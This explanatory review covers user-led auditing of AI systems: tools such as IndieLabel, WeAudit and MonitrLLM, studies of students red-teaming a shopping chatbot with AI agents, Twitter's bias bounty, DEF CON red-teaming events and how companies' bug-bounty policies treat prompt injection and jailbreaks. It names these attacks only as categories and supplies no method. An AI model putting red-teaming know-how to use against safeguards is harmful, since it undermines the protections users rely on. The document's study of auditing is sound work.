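But Dee and Ana both rate the reclaimed slur a point lower than their general strictness would suggest, and Ana rates the stereotype a point higher. One taste number for each person (p) and each comment (q) captures this pattern, with p = 1 for Ana and Dee, p = −1 for Ben and Cal, q = −1 for the slur and q = 1 for the stereotype. Dee's predicted rating for the stereotype becomes 2 − 1 + 0 + (1 × 1) = 2. If Perspective's score for that comment were 0.5 on the same scale, the chart would show a gap of 1.5, which would suggest that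 Perspective is too lenient here.

### What its users found in Perspective

Earlier expert audits had found that Perspective gave higher toxicity scores to comments that mention racial or gender identities and to phrases associated with African American English. Lam and colleagues compared these results with the findings of 17 people without technical training, who independently found the same kinds of problem. The participants also reported problems that had received little attention, including scores that were too low for hateful comments in polite language and too high for slurs that marginalised groups have reclaimed. Some thought Perspective was too quick to flag discussion of race or sexual assault.

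Participants sometimes disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when a commenter used it as an insult, while others wanted it gone from their communities altogether. A single average toxicity score would hide such differences. Stanford HAI quotes Lam's view that developers need to see them and choose deliberately.

The study is stronger than much of the other evidence that users notice things experts miss, because experts had already examined the same system. But the experts and the users worked at different times with different methods, and 17 people are too few to estimate how often such audits would find something new. The study also doesn't cover what happens after users write their reports. Lam, Pan and colleagues, in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, later announced a public version of the tool that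 lets anyone submit a report to the AI Vulnerability Database, a public collection of flaws in AI systems. This makes findings easier to record but doesn't oblige anyone to act on them.

### When the prediction gets the user wrong

The chart compares Perspective's scores with guesses at the user's ratings. Suppose Dee actually finds the stereotype harmless and would rate it 0. IndieLabel then shows her a much larger disagreement with Perspective than the real one, but she can read the comment and leave it out of her report. A wrong guess that hides a real disagreement is harder to catch. If Dee would rate a comment 4 and Perspective's score comes to 2, a predicted rating of 2 matches it, so she sees no disagreement on the chart and has no reason to open the comment.

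Stanford HAI reports that the team showed 20 labels are enough to train the model. But 20 labels reveal more about how strict a user is than about which kinds of comment they object to. With Lam's default settings, the model trains on 75% of the labels, or 15 out of 20, and ignores any that the user marked as unsure. Those 15 may include no reclaimed slurs, in which case the model has to predict the user's opinion of them from annotators who agreed with the user on other comments.

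The code sets the other five labels aside for checking but pools them with other people's ratings, so the check can't show how well the model fits this user. The code calculates Perspective's average error against the predicted ratings, which Lam describes in a note as the user's "(predicted) ground truth".

Random errors in the predictions partly cancel out across a topic with hundreds of comments, but a mistake about the user's taste pushes the predictions for similar comments in the same direction. Such mistakes are most likely for users whose views few annotators share, and these users also stand to gain most from running their own audits.

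Other research suggests that individual opinions about toxicity are hard to predict. In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) found that a neural-network form of collaborative filtering was of limited use for this. They got better results with methods that also used annotators' past ratings and demographics. IndieLabel's default model is simpler than their collaborative filtering model, so the result doesn't apply directly, but it is a reason to treat IndieLabel's predictions as a search aid.

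Lam's report format allows for this by storing each comment's predicted rating and the user's own decision, such as "Non-toxic", in separate fields. A developer can rely on the decisions and ignore the predictions. However, the claim that Perspective is wrong about an entire topic still depends on predictions for the comments the user never read.

### WeAudit and the help of other users

IndieLabel requires a large set of existing ratings, which nobody has for the unlimited number of images a generator can produce. WeAudit, a 2025 system that Deng and colleagues designed after studies with users and AI practitioners, instead lets auditors of image generators help each other. It divides the work into exploring, inspecting, reflecting, reporting, discussing and verifying.

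An auditor first enters two prompts and compares the resulting pictures side by side. Someone who suspects a bias about jobs might enter "a doctor" and "a nurse". Worked examples show what a completed audit looks like. The system also displays what other people have explored, so an auditor can see which topics they have neglected. An auditor who finds a problem describes it in a structured report and tags the kind of harm. Other auditors can discuss the report, and other users check whether they see the same problem.

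Forty-five students used WeAudit over three weeks and submitted 164 reports, of which 74% compared prompts. Some of DeVos's participants had compared searches on their own, but WeAudit makes comparison the obvious step. Comparisons based on a few pictures per prompt can still mislead. If a generator showed men and women equally often, one in eight sets of four pictures would show only one gender, so an auditor should run each prompt several times.

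### Do worked examples help?

Students who viewed more examples tended to report more. The correlation between the number of examples viewed and the reporting rate was strong, at 0.769 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship), but it doesn't prove that the examples helped.

Suppose some students spend one hour on the task and others spend three, and every student looks at two examples and files two reports per hour. The one-hour students will have seen two examples and filed two reports, while the three-hour students will have seen six and filed six. The number of examples seen would correlate perfectly with the number of reports filed, even if the examples had no effect. The influence could also run the other way, because someone who has already found a problem may open an example to see how to write it up. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show examples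 to a random half of the students and compare the two halves' reports.

Some students copied the examples. Copying helps a beginner learn what a good report contains, but it reduces the value of having many auditors. If ten people try variations of one example, a company learns a lot about a problem the tool's designers already knew and nothing about problems they hadn't thought of. The display of neglected topics encourages students to explore more widely, but their tags still clustered on a few kinds of harm.

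Examples could do less harm if they showed a method without suggesting a subject. An example about pictures of food could show how to compare two prompts without steering people towards the most familiar stereotypes about jobs. Tools could also hide the examples until auditors have tried a few ideas of their own.

### Checking reports without outvoting minorities

Eighty-four verifiers then judged the students' reports and agreed with them about 80% of the time. This suggests most reports described something other people could recognise. The other reports could still be right, because most verifiers may miss a harm that affects only a small group.

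In Kingsley's ratings, pages of exclusively heterosexual couples seemed harmful to 47.2% of people of marginalised sexual orientations and 27.7% of other participants. If a tool asked five random people from one of these groups to check such a report, and accepted it when at least three agreed, the report would pass about 45% of the time with the first group but only 13% of the time with the second. A majority vote thus magnifies the difference in opinion, and most panels would come from the second, larger group.

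Verification works better for questions of fact, such as whether the same two prompts still give different pictures, than for judging harm. When verifiers judge whether something is harmful, a tool could record who agreed and why, and keep a well-explained report even if most of them disagreed with it.

Deng and colleagues also interviewed ten practitioners who work on generative AI. The practitioners thought they could act on the reports and were interested in using them in their own evaluations. Interviews can't show whether a company would fix the problems. The study also had no group of students auditing without WeAudit, so it can't show how much the tool improved the students' work or which features mattered.

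### Dividing the work between people and AI agents

A later system, Human-Agent Audit Collaboration, did have such a comparison. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) extended WeAudit's approach with AI agents that help at several stages, and tried the system on a chatbot that recommends products to shoppers. Wrong advice can cost people money or hurt them, for example if the chatbot tells an older customer that a herbal supplement will control blood sugar.

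People can't test enough of a generative system by hand, and inventing harmful situations can distress them. Fully automated testing avoids both problems, but a model may miss harms that depend on the situation. Over four months, the researchers held 15 sessions with three industry practitioners to decide which tasks to automate.

| Activity | Who does it | What the agent contributes |
|---|---|---|
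| Explore: choose what to test | Auditor, with an agent's help | Suggests test messages and gives a reason for each |
| Inspect: read the reply and decide whether to go on | Auditor alone | Nothing |
| Reflect: identify possible failures | Auditor, with an agent's help | Flags failures and gives each a type and a risk level |
| Report: write up the finding | Auditor, with an agent's help | Drafts the report |
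| Synthesise: combine many audits | Agent alone | Groups the audits for a dashboard |
| Review: decide which findings matter | Practitioner alone | Nothing |

The dashboard includes failed attempts to expose a problem as well as successful ones, so a practitioner can see how often each kind of test succeeded. Readers of the Twitter threads about image cropping had no such record. When an auditor disagrees with the agent that flags failures, the dashboard shows both assessments.

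### More failures found, or more failures counted?

In February 2026, 71 students on one university course tested the shopping chatbot for 12 minutes with the agents and 12 minutes without them. About half started without the agents, and the rest started with them. Most had never done *red-teaming*, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a system misbehave. The average student's *attack success rate*, the share of test messages that produced a failure, was 4.0% without the agents and 14.2% with them. This difference was too large to attribute to chance.

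Thirty students did better with the agents, six did worse, and the other 35 found no failures with or without them. In total, the students recorded 11 successes in 248 messages without the agents and 51 in 310 with them.

Students also tried a wider range of tests with the agents, using an average of 3.3 kinds of strategy each instead of 2.5. The class had already tried every kind of strategy in the researchers' list without help, but about 22 students used the typical strategy with the agents, compared with 10 without. For a company with many testers, the agents would therefore help more by increasing testing in neglected areas than by finding new areas to test.

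The size of the improvement is less certain than it looks, because the students themselves decided whether an attack had succeeded. When the agents helped, students saw a list of possible failures before deciding, so they might have counted some replies as failures that they would have let pass without the list. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing whether the agents had helped.

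The same uncertainty applies to the messages students wrote themselves, which succeeded 12.9% of the time when the agents were available and 4.4% when they weren't. Students may have learned from the agents' suggestions and written better tests, as several said they had. They may also have become more inclined to see a response as a failure. The study can't separate these effects, which have very different implications for a company that wants to know how often its chatbot goes wrong.

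### How much judgement people handed over

Twenty-one students ignored the suggested tests, 33 used only those tests, and 17 combined them with their own. Twenty-four said the suggestions had given them ideas they might not have had, while six said the suggestions had narrowed their thinking to one kind of test. One student began writing messages in the agent's style after using a few of its prompts. This resembles the copying in WeAudit, except that an agent can keep producing new examples indefinitely.

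Later in the process, the students changed even less of what the agents gave them. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without edits. Reports written with an agent had a median length of 52 words, compared with 16 for those students wrote alone, but the extra words mostly came from the agent. One student felt more connected to the reports written without AI and admitted to not having "spent much time actually thinking" about the others.

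The agent that looked for failures flagged 275 of the 310 messages and replies, or 89%, so its flags did little to direct students' attention. On 96% of those it flagged, the student's final record gave the same type of failure as the agent's, and on 81% it gave the same severity. Some students said the agent caught problems they would have missed, while others complained that it flagged harmless replies.

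The 96% figure probably overstates how far the students deferred to the agent. They counted only 51 attacks as successful, so in at least 213 exchanges they recorded the type of failure the agent had assigned but did not count the attack as a success. They seem to have overruled the agent's main conclusion most of the time but kept its label. That would reflect better on the students' judgement than simple agreement, but it would make the records confusing for anyone who relied on the labels.

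Leaving the final decision to a person therefore did not ensure that the person thought about it. Park and colleagues distinguish between giving people material to reason with and doing part of the reasoning for them. An auditor who receives a suggested test still has to interpret the reply, but one who receives a finished report only has to press a button. The system could ask auditors to write down their own verdict before it shows them the agent's. This would take longer, but it would show how often people change their minds and in which direction.

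### What the four practitioners asked for

Park and colleagues then showed the students' records to four practitioners who evaluate AI in e-commerce. The practitioners tried the tool themselves, said what they would want to know from an audit, and searched the dashboard for answers. They liked being able to go from an overall pattern to the conversations behind it. One wanted to see the success rate for each category at the top, without clicking through many rows.

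They looked for different things first. One started with the most common failures and asked whether the model was at fault or the product lacked a filter. Another would forward privacy and fairness problems, however rare. A third put severity ahead of frequency. The fourth wanted to know who had taken part in the audit and what the broad label "safety" included.

They also wanted to rerun a successful test under the same conditions after a fix. They can't do this if a report includes only the fact that the chatbot gave dangerous advice. The report also needs the whole conversation, the version of the chatbot, and the reason for calling its reply a failure. A problem that a student finds once can then become a permanent test for later versions.

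The practitioners also asked when the list of strategies was last updated, why the agent had suggested a particular test, and whether they could make the suggestions more varied. One said the job had shifted from red-teaming to managing the agents that do it. Another worried that generated tests "converge upon averages". Some warned that companies might use such agents as a first step towards replacing human auditors.

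The study's own design illustrates one of their concerns. All four agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the shopping chatbot also ran on Gemini 2.5. If the model has a false belief about a product, the chatbot may repeat it and the agent checking the reply may accept it. Using another developer's model for the checks would reduce this risk, although models trained on similar data can share mistakes. If a company switches to a stricter agent for flagging failures between tests, its chatbot will also appear to have become worse, even if the chatbot is the same.

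The chatbot was a simple prototype, so its failure rate is weak evidence about the shopping assistants that companies sell. The students also mostly tested single messages. The researchers added longer conversations only after the students had finished, so the study doesn't show whether the agents help find problems that build up over many turns.

### What teachers in Hawai'i wanted from an audit

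All these tools start with categories that researchers chose, such as toxicity or a list of failure types. Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, started by asking a community what it wanted to check. In March 2025 they held four one-hour workshops at two public elementary schools on O'ahu, Hawai'i, with 22 educators, 15 of whom already used AI in their teaching. The state's public schools have to teach Hawaiian language and culture.

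The researchers showed participants real outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini. One was a maths puzzle for children in Honolulu about picking pineapples, a fruit that many Hawaiians associate with plantations and colonisation. In another, a chatbot played Captain James Cook and presented his voyages as feats of navigation. Others were pictures of a classroom in Hawai'i, which participants thought looked decades old.

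The teachers raised five main concerns about how AI represents their culture. It gets facts wrong, for example by mixing up traditional stories. It also covers Hawai'i only superficially, presents history from a Western point of view, overlooks the islands' ethnic diversity, and treats Hawaiian culture as something from the past. Comparing two prompts might expose the lack of diversity, but it wouldn't show a teacher that a chatbot had merged two stories about the demigod Maui.

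The teachers proposed three kinds of tool:

- A source tracer would show who wrote a source and who taught that person. Participants explained that stories and proverbs can have several legitimate interpretations, so they judge a source partly by its line of teachers. An ordinary citation doesn't contain this information.
- A display of perspectives would show whose views an answer includes and whose it leaves out.
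- A flagging tool would let teachers and pupils mark a questionable answer and say what kind of bias they see. Teachers wanted pupils to practise this as part of their education.

Zhao and colleagues combined these ideas into a design for a browser extension. A teacher unsure about an answer could look up earlier reports or send the answer to a more experienced member of the community. This helps with errors that majority voting can't catch because most voters don't recognise them. Participants in one workshop had never heard of the *'ohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, so they couldn't tell that an AI picture of one was wrong. Some didn't see the pineapple puzzle as biased. Five randomly chosen teachers might well have approved both the picture and the puzzle.

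Giving more weight to experts means someone has to choose them. One workshop wanted state education officials to oversee the tool, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred that each school run its own. Participants from the Hawaiian-language programme also feared that outsiders would misuse any material they shared. The design therefore keeps the collection on local computers under the community's control. This would make it harder for an AI company to use the reports to fix its model.

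Nobody has yet built or tested the extension. The source tracer would be particularly difficult to build, because language models can't reliably identify where an answer came from and many of the relevant sources aren't online. The examples steered the discussion towards culture, although the researchers didn't ask participants to focus on it. The workshops are good evidence that these teachers want information that general tools don't record, but they can't show that a specially designed tool would find more errors.

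### Recording what the user was trying to do

A community could investigate some of its own questions with MonitrLLM, a free browser extension (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026). After a conversation with ChatGPT, a user fills in a short form about what the conversation covered, what they wanted from it, how it went, and how satisfied they were on a scale of 1 to 5. The user also adds a link to the conversation, and the system saves the full text with the answers. A community can change the form's questions to suit its concerns.

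This supplies much of the context that the diary reports in DeVos's workshops lacked. Users can also review their reports and delete them later.

In a two-week trial, 26 college students submitted 206 reports. The researchers excluded 12 of the conversations because the links no longer worked, leaving 194. Average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, but in 45 conversations (23%) the student's rating or comments indicated a failure. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and called the answers helpful but wrong about 10% of the time. The student still gave a rating of 4, so a company that collected only ratings would have counted the conversation as a success.

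Students' conversations failed 30% of the time when they included follow-up messages and 12% of the time when they had a single question. Many of the students who continued were trying to repair a bad answer, though a company might take a long conversation as a sign of interest. People who get what they want from the first answer have less reason to continue, and difficult tasks such as debugging code tend to take more messages, so the figures don't show that asking a follow-up question makes failure more likely.

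The failure rate applies only to the conversations students chose to report. The researchers had asked for ones worth reflecting on, good or bad, so the rate across all the students' conversations could be higher or lower. The reported rate also excludes errors that students didn't notice, since a student who believed a false answer would probably have reported a success. The researchers counted seven conversations with factual errors and regarded this as a minimum.

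The trial was less community-led than the tool allows. Ojewale and colleagues wrote the questions and the categories of failure, and they recommend that future users of MonitrLLM help write both before collecting data. A group of teachers in Hawai'i could replace the satisfaction score with a question about whose version of a story the chatbot had told. They would still need somebody to maintain the server, decide who may read the conversations, and persuade the chatbot's developer to respond.

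## How companies recruit, pay and guide outside testers

Some companies recruit testers instead of waiting for complaints, and must decide whom to invite, what to pay for and how much to explain. Deng and colleagues asked 12 practitioners at nine technology companies how they had made these decisions. All 12 had tried auditing with users, on products that included image search, machine translation, chatbots and recommendation systems.

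Each practitioner gave an interview of up to an hour. Eleven of them then spent up to 45 minutes on design exercises. They sketched the report they would want from an audit and marked up two flowcharts, one of an audit that developers control and one of an audit that users control. The researchers exaggerated both flowcharts to prompt discussion of the trade-offs.

All 12 worked in the United States and cared strongly about fairness, and eight worked at companies with at least 25,000 employees. The sample can't show how common such audits are. But if these teams struggled, companies with less money or less interest in fairness would probably struggle more.

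### Why practitioners turn to users

All 12 practitioners already tested their products internally or with fairness toolkits, software that calculates measures such as each group's error rate. One engineer had used a toolkit to measure bias in language software but couldn't tell from the numbers why people with certain identities felt offended, so the team held focus groups. Another practitioner could measure how diverse a set of recommendations was, but couldn't determine how diverse it should be because users disagreed.

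The practitioners also wanted to cover their teams' blind spots. One team auditing a recommendation system had tried to do this with personas, which are invented users described on cards. The practitioner on that team concluded that a group of white people could not learn how Black artists saw the product from cards the group had made up itself.

Five practitioners wanted evidence for arguments inside the company. Three of the 12 had no official responsibility for fairness and had started auditing on their own initiative. One of these three had rarely spoken to the engineers, who were confident in their model, until users' comments gave them a reason to meet. Another practitioner found that complaints from users persuaded business managers more than graphs did. Needing such evidence is a good reason to talk to users, but it could distort what gets reported, because someone who needs to win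 an argument is likely to choose the most upsetting quotations, much as Twitter users posted their most striking image crops.

### From focus groups to report buttons

Most of the practitioners had started with interviews or focus groups. These reach few people but can change how a team understands its product. One team was building a model to predict who would donate money to a client institution. After talking to past donors from minority backgrounds, the team realised that its database consisted mostly of rich white people, and it changed what the model would predict.

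Nine practitioners had also tried to reach more people. One team used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to check a model that detects offensive sentences. The workers flagged many sentences that the model had passed. Another team paid workers to look for bias in software that reads handwriting in different languages.

Four practitioners had built auditing into their products. One led work on a plug-in for reporting harmful results from an image recognition service, and another built a website where people could try an unreleased chatbot and report what went wrong. Such tools let users report a problem while they are still looking at it, but only if they notice it.

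### Whom to invite

All 12 practitioners thought testers needed relevant backgrounds, but six had trouble deciding which backgrounds were relevant. When the team auditing image search tried to list the combinations of identities it should cover, one member said, "the demographics just blew up into a billion different categories".

Three genders, five age bands, six ethnic groups and a yes-or-no question about disability make 3 × 5 × 6 × 2 = 180 combinations. Ten testers for each would mean recruiting 1,800 people, or 36,000 across 20 countries. A team could instead start from the harm it suspects and recruit the people who would suffer it. That costs much less, but it works only for harms somebody on the team has already thought of.

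Companies can struggle to find suitable testers even when they know whom to invite. One US company wanted people from Japan and Korea to judge whether its system gave offensive labels to the sea between the two countries, which dispute its name. The company had few Asian employees and couldn't recruit enough suitable testers. Six practitioners relied heavily on personal contacts or existing relationships with users. This tends to preserve the blind spots the audit was supposed to cover, because a team with no connections to a community is also unlikely to notice when its product fails there.

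Companies may not know the demographics of the testers they recruit. All 12 practitioners had trouble collecting this information because of privacy and legal concerns. For example, a company that can't ask about sexual orientation can't tell whether there were any gay people on a panel that saw nothing wrong with a page of heterosexual couples.

Deng and colleagues point out that the testers best able to recognise a harm often belong to the group it hurts. They add that looking for more of it could damage these testers' mental health, as moderating violent content online can damage moderators' mental health.

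### What to pay for

All 12 practitioners paid their testers. Paying is simple when a company sets a fixed task, such as rating 50 sentences, but harder when testers explore a system freely and discuss what they find. One practitioner wondered whether to pay testers for time spent in the interface, for chatting or for coming up with hypotheses. Another's team considered paying users who gave plenty of good feedback, but dropped the idea because it couldn't define "plenty" or "good".

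Each obvious way to pay testers has a drawback. Hourly pay gives them no extra reason to search hard, and pay per report encourages them to submit trivial or duplicate reports. If a company pays only for confirmed problems, a careful tester who finds nothing earns nothing and has no reason to record unsuccessful attempts. The company needs those records to estimate how often a failure occurs. Paying for time, plus a bonus for useful reports, would be a reasonable compromise, although someone would still have to decide which reports were useful.

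One company also rewarded testers with status. It gave them stars, let them write each other recommendation letters, and ranked them on a leaderboard based partly on how much feedback they gave and how many other testers endorsed it. Testers enjoyed earning the stars. But endorsements, like majority votes, disadvantage people who report harms that few others recognise. Eight practitioners thought user-run audits could make more use of such social rewards, while some worried that this could also marginalise some testers further.

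### How much to tell testers

Practitioners had received reports from users who misunderstood the task or left out details the team needed. Eight practitioners wanted better ways to explain an audit's goals. One suggested giving testers a list of the kinds of harm an algorithm can do. Another, who worked on image search, wanted to encourage users to change one small word in a query and compare the results, which few users thought to do.

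Six practitioners worried that such help would make users think like the company. One who worked on a chatbot gave the example of asking testers whether an output was biased against Asians or women. A tester who reads that question will look for those two biases and may never consider disability or religion. The students who copied WeAudit's worked examples had a similar problem.

Writing instructions for testers takes both technical knowledge and training in research with people, and the person doing it often had only one of these. In most of the companies where practitioners discussed this, engineers without that training designed the tasks. The chatbot practitioner had the training but felt unable to design a good task alone without a deeper understanding of language models.

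A practitioner who audited recommendations found a way to help testers without suggesting an answer. Testers offered little criticism until the team explained why it had designed the system as it had. They then began to ask whether they wanted recommendations made that way at all. The explanation gave them reasoning to disagree with rather than a list of suspected harms to confirm.

### Who controls the audit

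One of the two flowcharts shows a developer-led design, in which the company picks the system, the testers and the tasks. The company knows what it is paying for and gets results its engineers can use, but it mostly finds the kinds of problem it asked about. The other shows a user-led design, in which users choose all of these and the company sees only the findings. Nine practitioners thought this design could attract people whom companies struggle to recruit, as Wikipedia attracts editors who care about a subject. One practitioner noted that only users with this much freedom could conclude that a product shouldn't exist.

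Companies are wary of giving up that much control, partly because testers might publish what they find. Deng and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from computer security, under which testers report a problem privately and may go public if the company doesn't fix it within a fixed period. This would protect the company from unexpected publicity while letting users keep the threat that makes companies listen. However, the rule suits flaws that have a clear fix, and a company might spend the whole period disputing whether a skewed set of pictures is a flaw at all.

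### Twitter's bias bounty

Companies run *bug bounties*, offering money to outsiders who find security flaws in their software. In a *bias bounty*, they offer money for evidence of harmful behaviour instead. Twitter held what it called the industry's first bias bounty in summer 2021, on the image-cropping algorithm that its users had tested the year before.

Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, had thought of the idea three years earlier at DEF CON, a large hacking conference. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) reports that the team cleared it with the company's lawyers, security staff and marketers in about four weeks. The chief technology officer's support helped, as did the fact that the code was already public.

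From 30 July to 6 August, anyone with an account on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for companies, could enter the contest. Twitter (2021) supplied the cropping model and its code, so entrants could run thousands of tests on their own computers instead of posting pictures and looking at the previews. They had to support their case with measurements and an argument about who would suffer and why.

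Most people entered at the last minute. Twitter had eight entries on the final evening and about four times as many by morning. Its staff had less than 48 hours to read and grade them before passing them to four judges.

### How entries scored

People disagree about what counts as harm more than they do about whether a security flaw lets an intruder in, so Twitter wrote a scoring guide. Each entry got points for the kinds of harm it demonstrated, and several factors then raised the total.

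Anita Lilla Verő, a computer scientist at Cambridge, published her entry, *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, with her own estimate of its score. She used household photographs from around the world, labelled with each family's income. She joined pictures of the same thing from poor and rich homes and let the algorithm choose between them. It tended to pick poorer families' floors and ceilings but richer families' shoes and washing detergent. She suspected that it favoured clutter in pictures of rooms, and shine and logos in pictures of objects.

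| Part of the score | Verő's estimate |
|---|---|
| Stereotyping | 20 points |
| Under-representation | 20 points |
| Erasure | 15 points |
| Damage to reputation | 8 points |
| **Base score** | **63 points** |
| Severity of the damage | 1.2 |
| Number of users affected | 1.3 |
| Likelihood | 1.3 |
| Strength of the justification | 1.0 |
| Clarity | 1.5 |
| **Sum of the factors** | **6.3** |
| **Total (63 × 6.3)** | **396.9** |

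The judges may have scored the entry differently, but if Verő read the guide correctly, it rewarded entrants far more for arguing that one result caused several kinds of harm than for showing that it affected more people. The factors are added together before they multiply the base score, so none of them matters much alone. With 1.0 instead of 1.3 for the number of users affected, the total would fall by only 5%, to 378. If she had claimed only stereotyping, it would fall to 126.

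Sasha Costanza-Chock, research director of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, praised much of the guide but objected to the extra points for harms that affect many people, Tech Brew reports. The objection was that small groups, such as trans people, sometimes suffer the worst harms, and the extra points would give entrants less reason to study them. This seems right in principle. On Verő's figures, the penalty for studying a small group was slight, though it could still have decided a close contest.

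### What won, and what it cost

Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, won first prize by altering faces to make the algorithm more likely to choose them. The changes that worked made faces younger, slimmer, lighter-skinned and more stereotypically feminine. The runner-up found that the algorithm rarely chose people with white hair and also examined how it treated disabled people in group photographs. The third-place entry showed that the algorithm favoured English over Arabic text in memes, and another prizewinner showed that it favoured emojis with lighter skin.

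Twitter's own researchers had mainly compared men with women and Black people with white people. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* acknowledged that entrants had raised harms to groups its earlier work had not covered, including veterans and religious groups. This is some of the better evidence that outsiders find harms a company's team misses, because the entrants and Twitter's researchers had examined the same model. However, a week left little time to check the findings, and several entries reported similar harms. Those harms may have been easy to find, or entrants may have had the same ideas about where to look.

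Twitter paid very little for the work done in its algorithmic bias bounty. In *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, Kayser-Bril calculates that the $7,000 in prizes equalled about two weeks' wages for a software engineer. A member of Twitter's ethics team said that finding the same biases internally would have taken a year. Five winners shared the money, and roughly 25 other entrants got nothing. Kayser-Bril puts the average payment for a security flaw, by contrast, at over $10,000. He argues that companies pay more for security because customers care about it and the law makes companies disclose data breaches, while the people a biased algorithm harms are often not paying customers.

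He also notes that Twitter opened a fairly unimportant algorithm. The company had already stopped cropping most photographs on its mobile app, so it risked little by holding the contest, and there was little left to fix in response to the winning entries. Entrants could not examine the algorithms that rank posts and target advertisements. Twitter did plan to use the scoring guide to assess its other models.

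### What became of the programme

Chowdhury hoped to turn the contest into a permanent programme, although Twitter had announced it as a one-off. *Elon Musk defends Twitter layoffs as critics see a ‘lack of care’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2022) reports that the company dismissed about half its staff in November 2022, soon after Musk's takeover. The cuts included Chowdhury's entire team, according to VentureBeat.

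The company, now called X, still runs a security bounty, but it accepts only reports that demonstrate a "security impact", so an entry like Kulynych's would probably not qualify. X also requires reporters to keep a flaw secret until the company closes the report.

The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) studied bounties for algorithmic harms and warned against treating them as a complete solution. Companies also need "digestive systems" to assess reports and act on them, which a contest doesn't create. Bounty platforms depend on the companies that hire them and usually let those companies decide whether a finding becomes public, so a tester who accepts a bounty may lose the ability to warn anyone else.

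### Testing in public

Chowdhury later helped organise a much larger event at DEF CON in August 2023. By the organisers' count, 2,244 people tested language models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and produced more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics. The companies got a large collection of failures from people they would have struggled to recruit themselves. But each person had only 50 minutes and chose from challenges the organisers had written, which favours problems that show up quickly in one conversation.

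At the following year's event, 495 people tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (McGregor et al., *To Err is AI*, 2024). A panel of the institute's staff rewarded testers who showed that the model's public documentation needed to change, for example because it failed to mention a hazard. Whether documentation needs to change is easier to settle than whether an output is harmful. Correcting it helps everyone who builds on the model, though it doesn't make the model itself safer.

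### What companies will accept

Someone who finds a problem outside such an event has to use whatever channel the company offers. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no public way to report a flaw, 40% paid for valid reports, and the rest took reports without paying. Only 48 companies mentioned problems specific to AI. The table shows how often their policies accepted or excluded some of the main kinds of these problems.

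| Problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the company's model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions that take over a model) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks (requests that get around a model's safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

Companies mostly welcome reports of threats to their data or property and are much less willing to hear about problems with their products' output. User auditors and people who report AI failures to public databases mostly find problems with output. Piao and colleagues compared companies' policies with 320 recorded incidents and found that most incidents concerned harmful content, while the policies concentrated on technical flaws. Piao and colleagues don't list bias as a separate category of problem, but they mention that some companies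 revised their rewards in 2024 to cover issues such as bias.

Companies that excluded a problem said that the model was behaving as expected, that the problem had no measurable effect on security, that nobody could reproduce it reliably, or that they had no direct way to fix it. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is a fair reason not to pay for jailbreak reports, since usually only the person who caused the bad output sees it. The same reasoning works badly for bias, because much of the harm comes from millions of users getting similarly skewed results.

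OpenAI introduced a Safety Bug Bounty in 2026, separate from its security bounty. It may reward reports of flaws that lead directly to user harm, case by case, if they include specific steps to fix the flaws. OpenAI excludes breaches of its content rules that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse, such as getting a model to be rude. It directs anyone who gains access to data or features beyond their permissions to the security bounty, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Jailbreaks are also out of scope, but the company sometimes runs private contests on particular dangers, such as biological risks, and invites researchers to apply, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*.

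A user who showed that ChatGPT wrote weaker job references for women might not qualify under these rules. The harm is real but indirect, and the user probably wouldn't know which specific step would remove it. Security researchers have a much stronger incentive. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its top reward for exceptional security flaws to nearly $172,000 (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*), compared with a top prize of $3,500 in Twitter's contest.

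### Finding the right form

Even experienced researchers have trouble working out where to send a report. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that many of the researchers they spoke to didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels. The table describes the four of these 12 systems that belong to leading AI companies.

| | Anthropic, through HackerOne | Google's AI bounty | OpenAI's content report form | OpenAI's security bounty |
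|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main scope | Vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities | Safety incidents | Vulnerabilities |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | No | No | No |
| Required fields | 5 | 8–9 | 6–9 | 4 |
| Provision for sharing with other organisations | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Provision for public disclosure | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The third column best fits an ordinary user with a complaint about an answer, but it is the only one of the four without a provision for sharing or publishing the report. Google also sends complaints about content to channels outside its bounty. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which lets people report anonymously, accept reports about any company's product, but the people who run them can't fix the product.

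The forms also don't collect details that developers need. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or other companies' products. Most forms have only a field for the model's name, sometimes with a blank box for everything else.

### Whether anyone answers

Among policies that mention AI, 65% include a commitment on how the company will respond, compared with 31% of other policies. Across the policies, these commitments range from a reply within 90 days to one "as soon as possible". Policies that mention AI are also more likely to promise some legal protection to people who report in good faith (67% compared with 18%).

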